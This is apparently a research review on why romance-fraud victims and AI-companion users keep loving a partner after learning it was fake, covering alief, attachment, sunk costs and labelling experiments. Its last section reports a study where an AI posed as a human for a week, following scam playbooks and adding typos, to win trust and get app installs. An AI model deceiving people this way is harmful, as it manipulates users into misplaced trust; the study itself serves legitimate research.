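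Vera's report fits this pattern well. She accepted that the man had lied about his name and face, but she went on treating his messages as evidence that he loved her, so a belief persisted as well as a feeling. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that would explain this. People who read a false story about someone also infer that person's character from it, and correcting the story may not correct those inferences. Vera had inferred the man's love from many conversations, and nobody had told her explicitly that it was false too.

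A memory can persist after someone stops believing it. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment in which suggestive interviews led some people to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened. After the debriefing, over half of those with the false memory gave it up, and only one person still believed in it. The other 38% stopped believing in the ride but still had some memory of it, which psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. One said, "But I really still have images of the balloon." The memories of someone deceived by an AI partner are harder to dismiss, because she really did read the messages.

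Corrections can work much better than this. Greenspan and Loftus gave some of their 439 participants false details about a filmed theft. After a debriefing that named and described those details, they no longer had any measurable effect. *Unringing the bell* (2024) also describes its debriefing as successful, in a study that planted false childhood memories in some of its 123 participants. But the participants in these studies had little reason to want the false information to be true, and nobody kept contacting them to dispute the correction.

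### Polite to a computer

Perseverance can't explain why some people respond warmly to a partner they have never mistaken for a human, because they had no false belief to correct. The earliest well-known case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in 1966. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist who reflects patients' statements back to them. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a question or a prompt. If a user mentioned her mother, ELIZA might ask her to say more about her family.

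In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on his chatbot ELIZA for months and surely knew it was a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how quickly people become emotionally involved with a computer. But people also want privacy when they write in a diary, which they don't mistake for a person, so her request alone may not show that kind of involvement.

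Experiments provide better evidence. In a 2000 review, Nass and Moon described studies in which people were polite to computers and returned their favours. In one well-known experiment of this type, people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did, even though they knew it had no feelings to hurt. Nass and Moon therefore attributed such behaviour to well-practised habits rather than a sincere belief that computers are something like humans. They argued that social cues set off these habits, and that people follow them without asking whether they apply to a machine.

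Language may be an especially strong cue that something is an agent. Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, argues that communication makes sense only between agents, and that even babies treat it as a sign of agency. People see agents even without language. When Heider and Simmel asked participants to describe a film of moving shapes, all but one wrote about characters who chased or fought each other. Reinecke doubts that a disclaimer at the bottom of a chat window can override such a deep tendency.

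This account fits the goodnight text that Jean Booth sent Donnie after her support group, because texting him goodnight was a habit by then. It explains less well why she loved him, since someone who thanks a cash machine doesn't miss it afterwards. As far as anyone knows, a human was reading Booth's messages, so a social response wasn't out of place, even though she was mistaken about who that person was.

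Someone who knows that their partner is a machine may still believe that it is conscious. Reinecke cites a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine came to believe that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient while testing it as a software engineer at the company. A user who accepts an AI label but still thinks that the AI loves them still holds the belief their feelings depend on, so the feelings haven't outlasted it.

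### Alief and make-believe

Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, names the kind of conflict Rose described between what she knew and what she saw when she reread the emails. The paper begins with visitors to a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. They believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but many feel dizzy and hesitate. Gendler calls this second response an alief. It is automatic, works by association, and typically combines how a situation appears, a feeling about it, and a readiness to act. The visitor sees a drop, feels afraid, and prepares to step back.

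Gendler distinguishes alief from uncertainty, forgetting and self-deception. The visitors would bet that the glass will hold, they remember that it is solid, and they readily say that it is safe. On this account, Rose believed the truth about the emails, but the emails still set off the old picture of the man, the tenderness and perhaps an urge to answer.

One of Gendler's examples may bear on how to word a disclosure. Paul Rozin and colleagues poured sugar into two bottles while participants watched. The participants then labeled one bottle "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle, though the effect was somewhat weaker than in an earlier study where the label simply read cyanide. The word seems to have disturbed them even though the label denied it. A label stating that "Ella is not a real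 woman" might likewise bring the woman to mind. This is a guess, since the study did not test emotional attachment.

According to Gendler, people can't get rid of an alief by deciding to, but new experience can gradually replace the old associations. If so, victims who keep the photographs, as Lucy did, or reread the emails would be prolonging the response, and victims who put them away should recover sooner. The interviews are consistent with this, but they can't show which came first, because people who are already recovering may find it easier to put the photographs away.

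Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases, while Albahari (2014) accepts that alief exists but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims. Booth's later payments give these objections some support. An alief may make someone flinch or reach for a phone, but Booth put her belongings in storage and moved in with her parents, which takes planning. She may have done so simply because she wanted the conversation to go on and believed, correctly, that it would stop when the payments did.

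In "Fearing Fictions" (1978), the philosopher Kendall Walton imagined a man named Charles at a horror film, who shrieks and clutches his chair as a green slime seems to come at him. Charles knows there is no slime. Walton concluded that he isn't literally afraid, because fear requires a belief that one is in danger. He has the bodily sensations of fear, and he counts as afraid within a game of make-believe. Gendler attributes the shriek to an alief, and adds that emotional responses seem fairly insensitive to whether a scene is real, imagined or denied.

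Among the fraud victims, the two interviewees who would have paid to continue a relationship they knew was false are the most like Charles. Caring about someone who doesn't exist is not in itself a sign of confusion. People pay for another season of a drama because they are fond of the characters, and nobody thinks they are deluded. But Charles knew from the start that he was watching a film, whereas these two had believed their relationship was real, and the persona wrote back to them about their own lives.

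People also have more control over make-believe than over alief. Gendler points out that we can imagine almost anything at will. Rose didn't describe her picture of the man as something she chose to call up, and she was distressed that she couldn't explain it to her family. Alief therefore fits her report better than make-believe. Walton's account seems better suited to someone who enjoys a romance with a chatbot character and can stop thinking about it at work.

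### Whom the victim loved

When police tell a victim that her partner was a criminal, they discredit the operator, the person who typed the messages. In the scam compounds, a different operator can even take over partway through the romance. The victim may never have had feelings about the operator and may instead miss the persona, as Paul did.

After the reveal, a victim still has much of what she remembers about the persona, including the words and the photographs. She has also told someone things she may never have told anyone else. Whitty and Buchanan found that victims described the persona as their ideal partner and felt able to talk about anything without being judged. The researchers compare this to the relationship between a therapist and a client. The outlook Harvey said he had gained was a real change in him. The operator's motives don't alter what victims confided or the relief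 they felt in confiding it.

Whitty and Buchanan also liken the end of these relationships to "sudden death", the psychologist Steve Duck's term for a breakup that follows a discovery such as infidelity. The comparison is limited because a woman who learns that her husband has been unfaithful must blame the man she loves, while a fraud victim can put all the blame on the operator rather than the persona. Lucy might have found it easier to stop loving the kind man if she had been able to see him and the criminal as one person.

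However, learning the truth can also spoil the memories. Judy had undressed for the persona on her webcam three times. Looking back, she felt that a gang of men had been watching and laughing, and she compared it to gang rape. She later found it hard to remember what she had thought of the persona. A victim's love may survive as long as she can still picture the persona as her audience, and fade when she pictures the operator instead. One case can't establish that, and no one would recommend what Judy went through as a way to recover.

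The evidence that people separate the persona from the operator also comes almost entirely from these 20 interviews, and the interviewer helped prompt that separation. Lucy was answering the question "Can you visualise the criminal now when you look at those texts and poetry?", which might well have led someone to start thinking of the writer as two people.

### Or they still half believe it

A simpler explanation for much of this is that some victims, like Booth and Lucy, have not fully accepted the truth. If a victim privately thinks there is a one in five chance the romance is real, it is easy to see why she still loves him, and she may not want to admit those odds to an interviewer.

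Belief can also come back. People who accept a correction often drift back towards their earlier belief (Swire-Thompson, 2022). A month after the corrections, 57% of the participants who believed the misinformation thought that the researchers had presented it as true. A victim who accepted the truth on the day the police came may therefore be less sure some weeks later. An interviewer who knows only that she once accepted it could mistake a returning belief for a feeling that outlasted the belief.

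*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* goes further and argues for an account of belief based on action. On such an account, Booth's payments might show that she believed Donnie was real, whatever she told her friends. But if she was paying to keep the conversation going, her payments show that she valued it and provide very little evidence about whether she thought he was real.

If the rival explanation is right and the effect comes from people who doubted the warning, the effect should be smaller among those who believed it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, it was not. On a scale from −3 for definitely innocent to +3 for definitely guilty, the average was 0.87 both among everyone who saw the warning and among those who agreed that the video was fake. In the third experiment, the average was 1.04 for the full group and 0.67 for those who believed the warning, so doubt may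 have accounted for part of the effect there. However, the researchers seem to have counted people who answered "maybe yes" as believing the warning, so that group may include people who were still unsure whether the video was fake.

Studying victims would require a more precise measure of belief. Gendler tests belief by how a person would bet, and here the bet must pay out only if the persona is real. A researcher could offer a victim either £10 for certain or £100 if an investigation finds that the man in the photographs wrote the messages. Someone who cares only about the money should take the £10 unless she puts the chance above about one in ten. On the same day, the researcher would ask how much she misses him and whether she would start writing to him again, then repeat the offer and the questions some months later. If victims miss him less as they come to think he is less likely to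 be real, half-belief is probably the explanation. If those who take the £10 miss him as much as those who don't, the feeling has outlasted the belief.

High stakes might also separate the two. The philosopher H. H. Price, whom Gendler quotes, described people who avoid walking under ladders but go straight under one when they are about to miss a train. He called their superstition a half-belief, which people drop when circumstances change. Gendler replies that she would shudder on a glass bridge even if her child were in danger on the other side. The stakes became high for Booth when Donnie's requests reached her rent money, but she still paid. That doesn't look like a half-belief. Either she believed in Donnie more firmly than she said, or she was paying for something that didn't depend on his being real.

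Rose's report fits both explanations. She stopped seeing the man in the emails once she had found the real one, perhaps because his reply removed her last doubt, or perhaps because she now had a living stranger to connect with the face. Whitty and Buchanan didn't ask anyone how likely they had thought it was that the persona was real, and by the time of an interview a victim may misremember how much she had suspected.

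## Why leaving can cost more than staying

A victim who is certain that her partner doesn't exist may still answer his next message because going without him would hurt more, at least that evening. Psychologists have studied several things that make leaving painful, but most of their evidence comes from people whose partners were real. The limited evidence from fraud victims comes mainly from the same 20 interviews.

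### Losing the person you turn to

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby built attachment theory on his observations of infants. When a caregiver is out of reach, an infant cries, clings and protests. Bowlby argued that this behaviour evolved because an unprotected infant is unlikely to survive, and thought that adults keep the same attachment system all their lives. *Adult romantic attachment* (Fraley, 2000) quotes Bowlby's description of loving someone as maintaining a bond and grieving as losing a partner. He wrote that the threat of loss brings anxiety, actual loss brings sorrow, and both are likely to bring anger.

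Chong (2022) explains in *Just Somebody That You Used to Know?* that adults in such a bond stay close to the other person, go to them for comfort when frightened, and feel freer to try new things because they have someone to fall back on. A breakup therefore causes distress and also removes the person who would normally relieve it. For a fraud victim whom the police have just visited, that person is the persona. If Bowlby was right, she may want to write to him most in the hours after she learns the truth, even if she fully believes the police.

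*The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013), an earlier paper from the same 20 interviews, describes how thoroughly a persona could fill this role. Scammers chatted with victims every morning and evening, and Whitty thinks the routine created a strong attachment. Judy talked to her partner for about two hours a night and lived for his morning email. She pointed out that people can share a house and talk much less. Leaving could also mean losing more than one person. Jane had grown close to Jim, a diplomat the scammers had invented to advance their story, and still missed his friendship when she was interviewed.

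Research on ordinary breakups supports Bowlby's account. *Physical emotional and behavioral reactions to breaking up* (Davis, 2003) surveyed more than 5,000 people online. Those with more attachment anxiety reported being more preoccupied with the lost partner and trying harder to get the relationship back. Chong asked about 320 adults how much they still wanted to turn to a former partner. The wish eventually faded until it was no stronger than their wish to turn to a stranger, but for the average person it took 4.18 years to fade halfway. *How long does it take to get over an ex?* (Reynolds, 2025) describes the published version of this research. Finding a new partner didn't speed up the process, and continued contact slowed it more consistently than anything else.

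The four-year figure may not apply to fraud victims, because the participants had met their former partners in person and spent an average of nearly five years with them. People may also stay in contact because they are still attached, rather than stay attached because they are in contact. But the finding about contact fits an observation by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy that people keep hoping and trying to restore the bond when a lost partner is still alive, which they don't do after a death. A victim who accepts that the persona never existed has nobody to hope for, but the account that sent the persona's messages may still reply.

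### Kindness after cruelty

Some scammers in Whitty's study became very angry when a victim didn't pay, and threatened to end the relationship or go out with someone else. Pam's partner broke up with her and then wrote again. She sent the money once the romance was "all on again".

According to traumatic bonding theory, alternating cruelty with kindness strengthens attachment. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* (Reid, Haskell and colleagues, 2013) gives the theory's two conditions as a marked imbalance of power and abuse that alternates with kind or neutral behaviour. Part of the explanation comes from learning experiments, in which people and animals take longer to give up a behaviour if its rewards were unpredictable. Someone whose partner has often been cruel and then kind again has reason to expect another cruel week to pass, whereas the same week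 from a partner who had always been kind would suggest that something had changed.

*Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (Dutton and Painter, 1993) tested the theory with 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Fifty of the women had experienced physical violence. The intermittency of the abuse and changes in the balance of power were among the strongest predictors of how attached the women still felt. Together, the total abuse, its intermittency and the power differences accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment six months later, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of intermittency. The women also described the abuse after leaving, so their feelings for their former partners may have affected what they remembered.

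Their attachment had fallen by about 27% over those six months. At that rate, it would halve in a little over a year, compared with about four years for Chong's participants. The two studies measured attachment differently, and feelings may fade fastest at first. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that bonds formed through abuse last unusually long.

*The Invisible Abuser* (Lesiak and Gelsthorpe, 2025) studied women whose circumstances were closer to those of online victims. All 18 were financially independent, many had lived apart from their abuser, and most wanted him back after he abandoned them. One of the women, Amelia, could recall no really happy moment from her non-abusive 12-year marriage, but said she could list 100 from the abusive relationship that followed. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that alternating affection and cruelty can create a powerful bond even without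 captivity or financial dependence.

However, the researchers recruited only women who said they had stayed purely because of their feelings, with no comparison group of women who were treated the same way and left. They also argue that abusers create the attachment deliberately, which is hard to establish from interviews with victims alone. The evidence of planning is better in romance fraud, where insiders from the scam compounds described written playbooks. But those playbooks were for building trust, and the scammers may have improvised the anger.

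Cruelty can't be necessary for a bond to survive disclosure, because Lucy remembered her partner as always kind and still couldn't let go of him. It is also unclear how often cruelty helps a bond survive. Reid and colleagues found no widely accepted theory of these bonds and no clear figures on how many victims form them.

### The money already spent and the meeting that almost happened

Whitty's paper sets out a seven-stage model of romance fraud. The victim is looking for an ideal partner and finds a profile that seems to fit. The scammer then grooms the victim over a long period, winning their trust and learning their secrets. The fourth stage is the "sting", the first serious request for money. The scammer may work up to it through small gifts or invent a sudden crisis. Fiona had known her partner for about a month when he sent a message begging for help, and she paid more than £90,000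 over a weekend. In the fifth stage, the requests continue until the victim runs out of money, leaves or learns the truth. In the sixth, which occurred in a few cases, the scammer pressed the victim into sexual acts on a webcam, sometimes for later blackmail. The seventh stage is re-victimisation.

Few victims went through every stage, and most of those who reached the last one had skipped the sixth stage. Whitty reports that when the police told victims about the scam, most went back to it or fell for a new one. The paper gives no count and groups these two outcomes together, though someone who starts again with a new persona may no longer care about the old one.

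Whitty suggests two reasons why victims find the fifth stage hard to leave, and both depend on hope. One is the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue something because of the money, effort or time already put into it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) found that theatre customers who had paid more for a season subscription went to more of the plays over the next six months. They attribute the effect to a wish not to appear wasteful. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) found that when continuing required a lot of further effort, participants were more likely to go on if they had already put in a lot. Theatre tickets and laboratory tasks are very different from a romance, but Whitty saw the same pattern in the interviews, although victims often thought they were close to obtaining the relationship rather than a profit.

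Sunk costs may also make it harder for a victim to accept that there is no relationship to obtain. Arkes and Blumer found that people who had sunk money into a project gave it a higher chance of success than people who had not. A victim who has paid £20,000 may therefore find the truth harder to believe than one who has paid £200, even with the same evidence. Once she accepts it, a dislike of waste should lose much of its force.

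The other reason is the near-win, an idea Whitty takes from research on gambling. Three lemons and an orange on a slot machine pay nothing, but they look close to a win, and some researchers think such results keep people playing. In romance fraud, the near-win is often a planned visit that falls through. The victim pays for a plane ticket, and then the partner claims to have had an accident on the way to the airport. Pam dressed up and paid £50 to get to the airport on the day her partner was due to land, because they were going to a cocktail party afterwards. A victim who sees the missed flight as bad luck takes it as a sign that they nearly met, when it ought to count as evidence against the partner.

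This is plausible, but Whitty inferred it from what victims said about failed journeys and did not compare these victims with others whose partners never promised to come. The paper also stretches the idea to cover repeat victims, for whom each new partner might be the real one. One man, who had fallen for the scam more than 40 times, may have been attached to the hope of finding someone rather than to any of the personas.

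### Shame and unrecognised grief

A victim who leaves usually has to explain herself or hide what happened. One of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees had a close friend nearby who told her the relationship was a scam, and she cut the friend off. When she found out the friend was right, she was too ashamed to say so, although she thought the friend would have comforted her. Betty hid the fraud from her children because she had lost their inheritance. She eventually told them some of it, and they stopped speaking to her. Jane's daughter said the money could have bought each of the children a house.

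Scammers can add to this isolation. According to Linderman, Donnie told Jean Booth that the friends who doubted him had also supported her unhappy marriage, and she began to avoid them. As other relationships weaken, the persona provides a larger share of the victim's remaining company. Vera cried that without her deceiver she would be alone again. But loneliness may also draw people into these relationships, and the interviews can't separate that earlier loneliness from isolation the relationship caused. They also don't show that shame keeps people in contact, since most interviewees described shame they felt after leaving.

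In 1989 the grief researcher Kenneth Doka introduced the term "disenfranchised grief" for grief over a loss that other people don't recognise, so that the mourner can't grieve openly or get much support. Whitty and Buchanan don't use the term, but their interviews contain several clear examples. Rose said she was most troubled that nobody understood how her feelings could remain. Some victims went to counsellors who had never heard of the crime and said they could offer little help. For many, the research interview was only the first or second time they had told the whole story, and most found it helpful to tell it without being ridiculed.

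A widow can expect people to send flowers and ask how she is, but a fraud victim who says she misses her partner is more likely to hear that he never existed, which she already knows. While she keeps writing to him, she can put off a grief she would otherwise face almost alone. Nobody has tested whether having others acknowledge that grief helps victims leave sooner. The closest example is Martina, who coped best after some of her children supported her, but they also sorted out her finances.

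### A simple model of staying in contact

These motives can be put together in a simple model. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and nobody has measured any of its terms. A person stays in contact as long as

pV + u + g > c + r

On the left, p is the probability she still gives to the partner being real, V is how much she values the future he promised, u is the comfort she gets from contact, and g is the grief that ending it would bring. On the right, c is what she loses through contact, including money, and r is the relief she would feel if it were over.

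Shame about admitting the fraud adds to g because it makes ending the relationship more painful. Isolation raises u because a goodnight message means more when nobody else sends one. Near-wins raise p. Money already spent has no term of its own, since it is gone whatever she does, but it can raise p, or add to g because leaving makes the loss final.

Suppose V is 100, u is 6, g is 10, c is 8 and r is 5. The right-hand side is then always 13.

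| Situation | pV | u | g | Left-hand side | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reveal, p = 0.9 | 90 | 6 | 10 | 106 | Continues |
| She fully accepts the truth, p = 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | Continues |
| p = 0, and support halves her grief | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 | Ends |
| The same support, but p = 0.05 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | Continues |

In this example the reveal removes about 85% of her reasons to stay in contact but doesn't change what she does. An observer would probably conclude that she hadn't believed it. Support that halves her grief then gets her to stop writing, which the facts alone did not. But she keeps writing despite the support if she thinks there is even a one in 20 chance that he is real. Any chance above 2% is enough, because a marriage and a home are at stake.

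A researcher could easily miss such a small remaining belief. If offered the choice between a certain £10 and a possible £100, she would take the £10, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that she accepted the truth and that her feelings had outlasted her belief. To detect a belief of 2%, the researcher would have to offer a sure payment below £2.

### When the partner disappears, and when it doesn't

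Exposed scammers often disappear, because their time is limited and someone who knows the truth and has stopped paying is a poor use of it. Comfort from contact then falls to zero. If she no longer believes he is real and the other numbers are unchanged, the total is 10 against 13, so contact ends even if nobody supports her. If she still thinks there is a 5% chance that he is real, the total is 15, and she keeps writing to an account that doesn't answer. She probably wouldn't do so for long, because writing to a silent account is a poor way to put off grief, so g would fall and lower the total.

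A partner's disappearance is a painful end to a relationship, and the victim has no say in it, but it forces a separation that she might not have managed herself. Moon, one of the women Lesiak and Gelsthorpe interviewed, couldn't sleep for months after her breakup and found being without the man worse than the abuse, but the pain stopped after a few months.

An exposed AI persona can carry on exactly as before, sending its usual goodnight message on the evening after the reveal and referring to what the user told it months ago. Each extra conversation costs very little, so the company or criminal running the persona has much less reason to drop a user who has stopped paying but may pay again. In the model, u stays at 6 and contact continues at 16 against 13, as in the second row of the table. The user has to end the relationship herself while the partner is still there to comfort her.

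If Chong's finding about contact holds for such partners, the attachment should also fade more slowly, though this is a guess based on human relationships. No study seems to have compared people whose AI partner disappeared after disclosure with people whose partner remained.

The contrast has exceptions. Vera's deceiver stayed and confessed, and the seventh stage of Whitty's model consists largely of fraudsters who came back with a new story. A company can also shut down or alter an AI persona overnight. The other terms may differ too. A user who learns that her partner is software has less reason to hope for a wedding than a fraud victim who thinks the man in the photographs might still turn up, so the promised future may matter less, though she may still hope that the AI cares about her. Contact may also cost her only a small subscription. If c were 2 instead of 8, the right-hand side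 would be 7, and she would stay even with support, because 11 exceeds 7. That wouldn't necessarily be a bad outcome, because at such a low cost she would lose little by staying.

### Compulsion and choice

In the model, a person weighs reasons and acts on the result, but many victims don't describe their experience that way. Judy said she felt completely addicted. Ave, in Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's study, could list the reasons to leave, but she compared reading them to telling a heroin addict that the drug would kill her. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that such attachment felt less like a choice than like psychological captivity. If they are right, a cost-benefit formula could mislead people who want to help and make it easier to blame victims for choosing badly.

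Whitty found several signs of addiction among the interviewees, such as needing more and more communication, losing control, and feeling withdrawal when the messages stopped. Whitty also notes that researchers dispute the term "addiction". Lesiak and Gelsthorpe cite work that finds parallels between addiction and attachment even in healthy couples. A strong craving for someone may therefore be an ordinary part of losing them.

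Researchers could count the craving as part of u or g, but they could then explain whatever a victim does by adjusting the values afterwards. The model would make testable predictions only if they measured its terms before they knew whether she had stayed.

Some of the women also did things that fixed values for leaving and staying can't explain. Three moved to another city to stop themselves from seeing the man. Emma looked for work far away from him and let her parents believe that she was leaving for an amazing job offer. These women sought distance because they expected to want something different later and to act on it. Someone who expected to keep preferring to leave wouldn't need that safeguard.

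The model can represent this if its terms change during the day. For the victim whose grief support has halved, the morning totals are 11 for contact and 13 against, so she ends it. Late at night, when she is alone, the comfort of a message might be worth 12 instead of 6. The total for contact is then 17, and she writes to him. In the morning, she therefore has good reason to make writing harder. If she can make it hard enough to add 5 to the total against contact, that total rises to 18 and she does not write that night. On this view, a real compulsion can still respond to obstacles.

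The women's experience partly supports this. Amelia had felt free in the few weeks since her move, although stopping at a petrol station near her old home still caused her massive anxiety. Ali moved two and a half hours away and still couldn't leave for good. Moving would help even less if a woman's partner existed only in messages, since she would take her phone with her.

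## Experiments that tell people their partner is an AI

As far as anyone knows, humans produced the personas that the interviewed fraud victims loved. The victims also learned the truth at different times and in different ways, so it is hard to say how much the timing mattered. In experiments with AI partners, researchers can control who writes the messages and when and how participants find out. They can show two groups the same messages and tell only one group that an AI wrote them, or they can tell everyone at a chosen moment. In most of these experiments, researchers tell participants in advance. In a few, they reveal it later, but mainly to study trust or control rather than love.

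### Told before the conversation

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 students at German universities spend 15 minutes getting to know a stranger online. Each participant answered a question, read the partner's answer, and went on to the next. Some groups made small talk. In the "deep-talk" groups, the eight questions were more personal, on topics such as a most treasured memory or what the participant valued most in a friend.

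The researchers had prepared the stranger's answers in advance. They had collected answers from 20 people in a laboratory and used those of three men and three women, chosen at random. They had also asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to answer as six invented students. Random delays of a few seconds made the exchange seem live. With both sets prepared, the researchers could label either one as human or AI, so some participants read an AI's answers and thought a human had written them, while others read a human's answers and thought they came from an AI.

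Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping. Among the 334 people in the deep-talk groups, closeness averaged 4.17 when the partner was labelled human and 3.72 when it was labelled an AI. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the label accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in closeness (p = 0.028).

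People who thought they were talking to an AI still grew closer to it. Their closeness score rose by 1.03 points during the main exchange, compared with 1.21 for people who thought the partner was human. Subtracting these gains from the final averages gives starting scores of about 2.7 for the AI group and 3.0 for the human group. More than half of the final gap therefore existed before the main exchange, when participants had only shared their names, ages, home towns and subjects of study. The label seems mostly to have lowered people's expectations, and had less effect on how they responded to the conversation itself.

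These averages combine the human and AI answers. With the human label, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the human ones (4.48 against 3.85), apparently because the AI disclosed more about its invented lives. With the AI label, both sets scored about 3.7, judging from the published averages. The AI label therefore lowered closeness by around 0.7 points for the AI's answers and less than 0.2 for the human ones. The 0.7-point drop is the relevant one for someone deceived by an AI, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance, because the study found no significant interaction between the label and the true source.

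Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI label made people less motivated to take part. Participants wrote about 182 words with the AI label and 198 with the human one, and those who wrote more felt closer. But people may also write more because they already feel close. Even if writing more does make people feel closer, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference in length would explain only about a quarter of the gap in closeness. What people wrote was equally personal under both labels.

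These results may not apply to romance. The researchers matched people with partners of the same gender, recruited only heterosexual students, and described the study as one of friendship. They also excluded people with mental health problems, who may be more likely to rely on a companion chatbot. The answers came from a model available in February 2024 and could not respond to anything the participant had said. A current system would respond and remember, which would probably increase closeness, but it isn't clear whether the difference between the labels would grow or shrink.

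Participants also played a game in which they could transfer real money to their partner, which could have measured their behavior. The researchers dropped this measure because almost half of participants (47%) transferred the maximum, leaving too little variation to compare the groups.

### Who seems to care

Feeling close to a stranger after 15 minutes has little to do with feeling loved. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to empathy, which is nearer to it. In nine studies with 6,282 people, participants described emotional situations and read AI-written replies. They found replies labelled as human-written more empathic and supportive than those labelled as AI-written, and felt better after reading them.

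The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This makes sense because a reader can check from the words alone whether a reply has understood the problem, but has to take the caring on trust. A romantic partner's messages mostly express caring, so an AI label may do more damage in a romance than it did among Kleinert's students. Participants also chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some would rather wait days or weeks for a human reply than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

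Some of Rubin's participants suspected, without any prompting, that an AI had helped write a reply labelled as human, and they rated that reply as less empathic and supportive. Their suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or they may have found the reply hollow and then guessed that an AI had helped write it. The result therefore doesn't establish that suspicion makes a reply less comforting, or that a reveal would do so even more. In either case, participants were rating a stranger's reply and had no relationship with its author to lose.

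An AI label can also help. Across six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people who got support from an AI were less afraid of being judged than people who got it from a human, and that this improved their well-being. The AI also exceeded their low expectations of its empathy, which made the support seem more effective. A recent review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, reports that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate text as less empathic if they think an AI wrote it.

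This matters for disclosure because shame was a large part of what fraud victims described. Judy, who had undressed on her webcam for a persona, was haunted by the thought of a gang of men laughing at her. She might have been less distressed to learn that only software had been watching, although a criminal could still have kept the recording. Learning that a partner was an AI may therefore reduce a victim's humiliation as well as their romantic feelings. None of these experiments tested this, because their participants had not been misled into confiding anything they could later regret.

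### Sam and Chatbot D12

An advance label can also affect people who don't believe it. In Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, 22 adults had short conversations with two chatbots about their health, work, social life and goals. The chatbots were identical and followed the same script, but the researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam.

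*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people wrote more to Sam, a chatbot introduced as human, than to the other chatbot. They also found Sam more comforting and thought Sam more capable of feeling and acting, though most suspected that both were chatbots. Laban told Dolan that the framing itself had caused the effect, rather than any belief that Sam was human.

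That may go too far. The paper's abstract says that participants held a "false belief" that Sam was human, and a person who thinks Sam is probably a bot may still write politely in case he isn't. Participants may also have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. Sam had both a human name and a human job, so the study can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the claim to be human. If the name alone produced the effect, a companion app could honestly state that a character is an AI and still benefit from giving it a human name.

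Participants responded more favorably to the human framing on some measures, but not all. They rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it, though they wrote less. They trusted D12 and the partner presented as human about equally.

### A week with a stranger, then the truth

The experiment closest to a romance fraud is by Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed insiders from the scam compounds. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that each would text with two partners over WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI. They had to text each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and the conversations stayed platonic. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, mostly for lack of time or interest, which left 22.

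The AI partner posed as either Jairam, a software engineer from Mumbai, or Ananya, a social media consultant from Delhi, whichever was the opposite gender to the participant. It ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extra software broke its messages into short bursts, added typing errors, delayed its replies and kept it offline at night. The plan for the week came from scammers' playbooks. On day four the AI partner pretended to be ill to gain sympathy. On day five it mentioned helping a friend with an app, and on day seven it asked the participant to install it. The human partners, who had six hours of training, followed a similar plan and recommended a different app.

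At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (whether they could confide in the partner) and sense of connection, and was not statistically significant for reliability. When asked to install the app, 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human.

With so few people, the true gap in compliance could be much smaller or larger. Some of the gap may also reflect which app people wanted, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app. The experiment shows that an AI could keep up a human persona for a week and gain enough trust for some people to act on its request. It doesn't show that AI generally beats professional fraudsters at winning trust, because the human partners were university staff who sent messages as part of their job,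 and real scammers have more practice and much stronger reasons to succeed.

After the trust questionnaires, participants read a message saying that one of their two partners had been an AI. When asked which, 20 of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight. In their view, participants who had overlooked or excused the AI's oddities now saw them as obvious signs.

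The participants must have had real clues, because people who were just guessing would have got 20 or more right less than once in 10,000 tries. Hindsight can explain why the signs had seemed innocent before, but not this accuracy. The question also made the task easy, because it had only two possible answers and the message described the AI as "designed to build trust". Anyone who had noticed that one partner was much warmer could have worked out the answer, but a person with a single online partner has nobody to compare that partner with.

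The result doesn't show that participants secretly knew a partner was an AI, either, because nobody asked them during the week whether they thought so. Interviews with fraud victims have the same problem. Some participants had brief doubts. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

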